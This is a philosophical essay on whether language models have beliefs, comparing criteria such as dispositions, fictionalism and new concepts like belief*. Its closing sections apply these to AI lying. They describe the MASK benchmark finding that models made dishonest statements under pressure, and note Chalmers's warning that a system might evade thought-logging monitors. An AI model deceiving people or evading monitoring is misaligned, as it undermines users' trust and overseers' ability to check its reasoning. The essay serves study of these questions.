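Davidson treated language as the deciding criterion, while Ramsey and Stalnaker chose action. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, chooses dispositions, including dispositions to feel and infer things as well as to act. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will say so if asked, refuse to wear them, recoil at the sight of them and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. Schwitzgebel holds that the belief is nothing more than this pattern, just as being an extravert is nothing more than acting and feeling as extraverts do. On this view, an alien with the same dispositions would have the belief too, however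 strange its insides were.

Schwitzgebel supports this by asking why we care what people believe. Suppose your friend Trina believes plaid dungarees are hideous, while your friend Jordan "schmelieves" it, which means Jordan has the same dispositions produced by a different kind of brain. You would want a word for what they have in common, because it gives you a reason not to buy either of them plaid dungarees. He thinks this would be the more useful word, and that we should have meant this by "belief" all along.

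Other philosophers decide by looking at a system's inner workings. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, describes an account by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum on which people acquire beliefs automatically, feel bad when evidence contradicts them, and hold them more strongly as time passes. Language models probably don't meet these conditions. Shevlin replies that the right conditions depend on what we are trying to explain. For example, vertebrates and insects detect light with different kinds of cells. A theory of vertebrate vision should include the vertebrate kind, but a theory of animal vision that required it would leave out insects. Similarly, a theory of human belief may be too narrow to cover belief in general.

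A single criterion gives clear verdicts and makes it easier to treat animals and machines consistently. But people who disagree about the criterion will still disagree about the model, and even those who agree that belief depends on dispositions may disagree about which dispositions count. As Schwitzgebel points out, a text-only model could never believe anything if belief required dispositions to bodily action, but it might if dispositions to produce language were enough. On his own view, the model would also need conscious experience to be more than a borderline case of a believer.

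### Requiring all of them

Hardly anyone explicitly requires a believer to meet every criterion, though Davidson came close, because language in his sense already included interacting with things in the world. Goldstein and Levinstein look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. If we required every criterion, nobody would dispute the positive verdicts, since anything that qualified would resemble an adult human in every respect philosophers have thought important. We would also avoid crediting a system with beliefs because of a single impressive ability.

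The drawback of this response is that it denies beliefs to dogs and babies. We would still have to explain why the dog walks to the left box, and the natural explanation is that it takes the food to be there. We would need a new word for the dog's state, and we would use that word to explain behavior much as we now use "belief". A robot that met Davidson's conditions would have beliefs, so someone who adopts this response to exclude machines may end up crediting a robot with beliefs while denying them to a dog.

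Paralysis also poses a problem for the action criterion. A completely paralysed woman who sees the food go into the left box surely believes it is there. We could exempt her because an injury prevents her from acting, which isn't true of a text-only model. But the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, creatures that are rooted to the ground and think about the weather but have never been able to act. If they have beliefs, then something can have beliefs without ever having been able to act. Strawson describes them as conscious from the start, though, so a sceptic can accept that they have beliefs and still deny that the model does.

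### Accepting any one of them

The most permissive rule is to credit a system with beliefs if it meets any one of the criteria. Under this rule, the dog, the paralysed woman and the text-only model all have beliefs. Dennett was similarly tolerant, though he was not defending exactly this rule. In a passage Shevlin quotes, he says he is "gladly paying the price of a few recalcitrant intuitions" in return for a more general theory.

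Treating any one criterion as enough for belief may require giving up more than a few intuitions. Block's lookup-table machine would have beliefs because it converses well, and a chess computer would have them because its evaluation of the position guides its moves. Shevlin replies that a chess computer's states concern only chess and combine only with each other, whereas a language model has belief-like states about almost everything people write about and can combine them to reach new conclusions. This difference is real, but anyone who relies on it also requires breadth, and so no longer treats any one criterion as enough.

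We would also learn less from the word "believes." If we hear that a woman believes the food is in the left box, we expect her to look there when she is hungry and to say so when asked. Under the permissive rule, we could expect only one of these and would have to ask which.

### Reporting a profile

Another response is to give up the yes-or-no answer and describe how closely a system's state resembles a typical belief in each respect. Shevlin favours this approach and takes it partly from Andy Egan's work on delusions. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced a close relative, and they can be hard to persuade otherwise. But they often don't connect this claim with the rest of what they think, and may not try to work out who replaced the relative or why. Egan suggested that such delusions are halfway between believing and imagining, and that a state can be more or less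 like a belief along many dimensions. Shevlin's possible examples of these dimensions are responsiveness to evidence, use in a wide range of inferences, and emotional weight.

Ordinary human beliefs also vary in these ways. A religious conviction may last a lifetime and shape who someone's friends are, while a belief about where you left your glasses lasts until you move them. A text-only model's state about the food would score well for use in inference and fairly well for responsiveness to evidence, since it changes when the user supplies a correction. It would score low for emotional weight, and also for duration, because it disappears when the conversation ends. The dog's state would score higher for emotional weight and much lower for inference.

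A profile that scores a model on each dimension separately keeps information that a single verdict loses. However, it doesn't settle how to weigh the dimensions, and someone deciding whether to hold a company responsible for its model's deceit needs a threshold as well as scores. The threshold can vary with the purpose. Before letting a robot hand out medicine, we might require its record of where the pills are to persist through interruptions and to change when somebody moves them, without requiring the robot to have feelings.

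### Treating the beliefs as a useful fiction

Some philosophers allow us to speak of a model's beliefs as long as we don't mean it literally. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, develops this idea for what chatbots say. Leading theories of language imply that a chatbot's outputs are meaningless, because it has no communicative intentions and follows no conventions. Yet people plainly learn things from chatbots. Mallory reconciles these claims using Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe, in which objects called props determine what players should imagine. Just as a child playing with a doll is meant to imagine that it is a baby, a user reading a chatbot's text is meant to imagine that a character has said something.

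People who play this game need not be deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, was alarmed when his secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to the program, and he thought it had caused delusional thinking. Mallory finds this implausible. If the secretary had really believed she was among the first people to meet a new form of life, we might expect her to have worried about switching the computer off at night. More likely, she was absorbed in a fiction and wanted privacy, as someone might at a sad film.

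We can also learn about the real world from a game of this kind. When you type a sum into a pocket calculator, you treat it as answering a question, although it knows nothing about numbers. You learn the answer because its outputs reliably match correct arithmetic. Similarly, "Siri says the film is on at eight" is literally false on Mallory's view, but your friend can still learn from it when to arrive.

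Mallory's theory is about what a chatbot's words mean, and he treats what its network represents as a separate question. A parrot's brain may represent things even though its words mean nothing. So someone could accept the theory and still think that the model has beliefs. Shevlin examines a view that goes further and treats the beliefs as fictional too. He adapts it from work on role-play by Shanahan and others. On this view, we understand a model's behaviour by treating it as a character with beliefs, but nothing behind the character has any.

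Shevlin raises two objections. The first is that developers often design companion chatbots to make users forget they are dealing with a fiction, so users may find it hard to keep the necessary distance. The second, more serious objection is that characters in plays and novels behave intelligibly because actors and authors with real beliefs make them do so. If no such person is behind the model's character, the fictionalist has to explain why predictions based on the character's beliefs succeed. One answer is that a model stitches together pieces of human writing, much as players in a Surrealist game each add to a drawing or story after seeing only a fragment of it. Shevlin thinks this answer fits base models, which drift from voice to voice, better than assistants that keep a steady character while they search the web and take in new information.

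A fictionalist could say that training takes the role of the author. This is a reasonable account of the character's style, but it does little to explain how the agent looked for a report in the wrong folder and then corrected itself. Even if the agent's belief is only part of a story, something outside the story must be tracking the file and guiding the search, and that does much of what a belief does.

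Mallory, writing in 2023, limited the theory to the chatbots of the time. He allowed that later systems might have intentions of their own, or might give us other good reasons to think they really speak.

### Introducing a new concept

If the word "belief" causes the trouble, we could define another one. Schwitzgebel proposes "belief*", which has the same behavioural pattern as belief but carries no commitment about consciousness. A language model believes* something, such as that Paris is the capital of France, if it roughly meets five conditions:

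- It consistently says so when asked directly.
- It often says so, or says things that fit, when the matter is relevant to something else it is writing.
- It rarely denies it or claims not to know.
- It draws the obvious conclusions when they matter to what it is writing.
- These dispositions are fairly stable unless it receives evidence against the claim.

In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that language models met these conditions for well-known facts but not in general. When asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered iron and then, later in the same reply, the correct answer, cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. Both models are now old. Smolin and Wilder found consistency in the best recent models, which suggests that belief* has become more common.

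The definition separates a belief from a disposition to say something. In the earlier example, a model answers "in the left box" on a user's instruction but tells a friend in a private note to look in the hand. It meets the first condition for the left box but fails the second and third, so it doesn't believe* that the food is there. The fifth condition also helps, because if the user reports moving the food to the right box, a model that had believed* it was in the left one should change its answer, while one that is following the instruction will go on answering "left". The definition fails to distinguish pretence from belief* only if the model pretends in everything it writes and adjusts the pretence to new evidence as a believer would.

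A concept that also covers internal states could apply to that case. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, introduces generalized propositional attitudes, which need not be exactly belief or desire and need not belong to a mind. Their content need not have the structure of a sentence, so they can include a mouse's map of its surroundings, which can be right or wrong. Even a thermostat can have such attitudes if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of 70.

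Chalmers wants researchers to infer these attitudes from a system's mechanisms. His long-term aim, which he calls thought logging, is to keep a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. The log would have to record whole propositions, because a model in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". It would also have to record the model's attitude to each proposition, since a model might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. In the case of total pretence, a complete log would show whether the model represented the food as being in the hand and had a goal of hiding this. Researchers can't yet produce such a log, and Chalmers warns that a sophisticated system might find ways to evade it.

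In a later paper, *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers describes the models we talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which he defines by behaviour alone. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that quasi-belief has the same definition that interpretationists give for belief, but Chalmers offers the definition only as the meaning of a new term. Even a robot vacuum cleaner can have quasi-beliefs by this definition, and Congdon objects that this dilutes the notion. The dilution matters less if we only want to predict what a model will do, but then saying that a model has quasi-beliefs gives us no reason to treat it differently from the vacuum cleaner.

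The cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul made a comparable proposal about knowledge. They define instrumental knowledge by a set of abilities, such as producing appropriate outputs in a task, and contrast it with the worldly knowledge that people have. They credit language models with instrumental knowledge and think the models may also have some worldly knowledge.

A definition of belief based only on abilities would not separate believing something from being disposed to say it. The model with the secret instruction can answer "left" and can also write "look in the hand", and a novelist can put the food anywhere. To tell which claim the model accepts, we have to find out which one it relies on when it isn't following the instruction or telling a story. Schwitzgebel's conditions come closer to capturing this, because they concern what the model does across many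 contexts and not just what it could do.

Yildirim and Paul hold that a language model has worldly knowledge to the extent that it has a world model. Othello-GPT has a simple model of its board, but it is less certain that systems trained on ordinary text have a model of the real world. A single system may therefore have worldly knowledge of chess but only instrumental knowledge of kitchens.

Goddu, Noë and Thompson, in *LLMs don’t know anything*, reject even instrumental knowledge, partly because they think the proposal treats language models as agents when they are only models. A weather model can predict rain without knowing that it will rain. This objection has some force against a network that only continues text, but less against an agent that uses its predictions to search folders, because a weather model doesn't act on its predictions.

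New concepts let people with different theories of belief describe the same findings without first settling their dispute. Chalmers thinks we may need several notions (belief1, belief2 and so on) and that the argument over which is really belief is at least partly about words. But Schwitzgebel expects people to forget such qualifications. If a nursing robot goes to the drawer where it left the pills yesterday, finds it empty and asks whether somebody moved them, its colleagues will say that it thought the pills were there, without adding that they mean this in a special sense. He expects the meaning of the ordinary word to change as a result. Until it does, some listeners will take "the robot believes" to imply that the robot is conscious.

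### Lie, mistake or false sentence

The choice of response matters when a model says something false. Suppose that the food is in the user's hand, and a text-only model tells a visitor, "The food is in the left box." In one version, the user had told the model that the food was in that box, while in another, the user had told it the truth and asked it to deceive the visitor.

Under the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), you lie if you tell someone something you believe is false and intend them to believe it. Someone who sincerely says something false has therefore not lied. A lie can also turn out to be true. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tries to mislead his guards by saying that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and by chance the comrade is there.

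The responses give these verdicts on the text-only model:

| Response | The user misinformed the model | The model knew of the plan to deceive |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion decides (competent language) | Mistaken | Lied, if it intended to deceive |
| One criterion decides (direct contact with things) | Only a false sentence | Only a false sentence |
| All criteria required | Only a false sentence | Only a false sentence |
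| Any one criterion | Mistaken | Lied, if it intended to deceive |
| Graded profile | Mistaken to some degree | Deceptive to some degree |
| Useful fiction | The character is mistaken | The character lied |
| New concept | Has a false belief* | Deceived in a correspondingly new sense |

Those who deny that the model has beliefs may also have to deny that it makes statements. Under one common definition in the Encyclopedia, a speaker who states something must believe that the words have a standard use in some language and intend the hearer to recognise that use. A system without beliefs can't meet this condition. Hattangadi and Schoubye would go further and deny that the output is a meaningful sentence, though they accept that people can gain true beliefs from such outputs.

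Even if the model has beliefs, it isn't necessarily lying when it says something false, because lying also requires an intention. James Hendler, a computer scientist quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?*, says that an AI system has no intentions and so can't lie by definition. The model that followed the user's instruction is a hard case because it may have meant to deceive the visitor, or it may have been playing a part, and an actor who says false things on stage isn't lying. Dung and Thormann (2026) discuss how researchers could tell whether a model is a deceiver or is only playing one.

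Some of the responses have led to new definitions of deception. In *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, Thormann (2026) uses Chalmers's notion to avoid the objection that language models have neither beliefs nor intentions. In *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, Dung (2025) sets the minimum condition that a system can produce false beliefs in others to achieve its own goals. He then profiles each system that meets it by its skill, flexibility in learning, inclination to deceive, explicitness and awareness of its situation. The model that deceived the visitor at the user's request might fail the minimum condition, because the goal was arguably the user's.

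Researchers who test models for honesty rely on some notion of belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates accuracy (whether a model's beliefs match the facts) from honesty (whether its statements match its beliefs). Of the 30 models tested, even the most advanced readily made statements under pressure that conflicted with what the researchers took them to believe, and when asked, they acknowledged having lied. Someone who thinks models have no beliefs can accept these results as evidence that the models' answers change under pressure, but would need another justification for calling those answers lies. The models' confessions would not provide one, because they are the same kind of output as the answers.

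Shevlin suggests that a word like "deceit" applies when a model shows a stable pattern across many contexts, and that one odd reply isn't enough. He compares this to the law, which uses practical standards for free will and causation while philosophers still debate both.

This pattern also shows how to correct the model. If it gave the visitor a false answer because it had been misinformed, telling it where the food is should be enough. If it was following an instruction to deceive, it already has that information, and someone has to change the instruction or the training that made the model follow it. Someone who says the model only produced a false sentence still has to find out which remedy would work.
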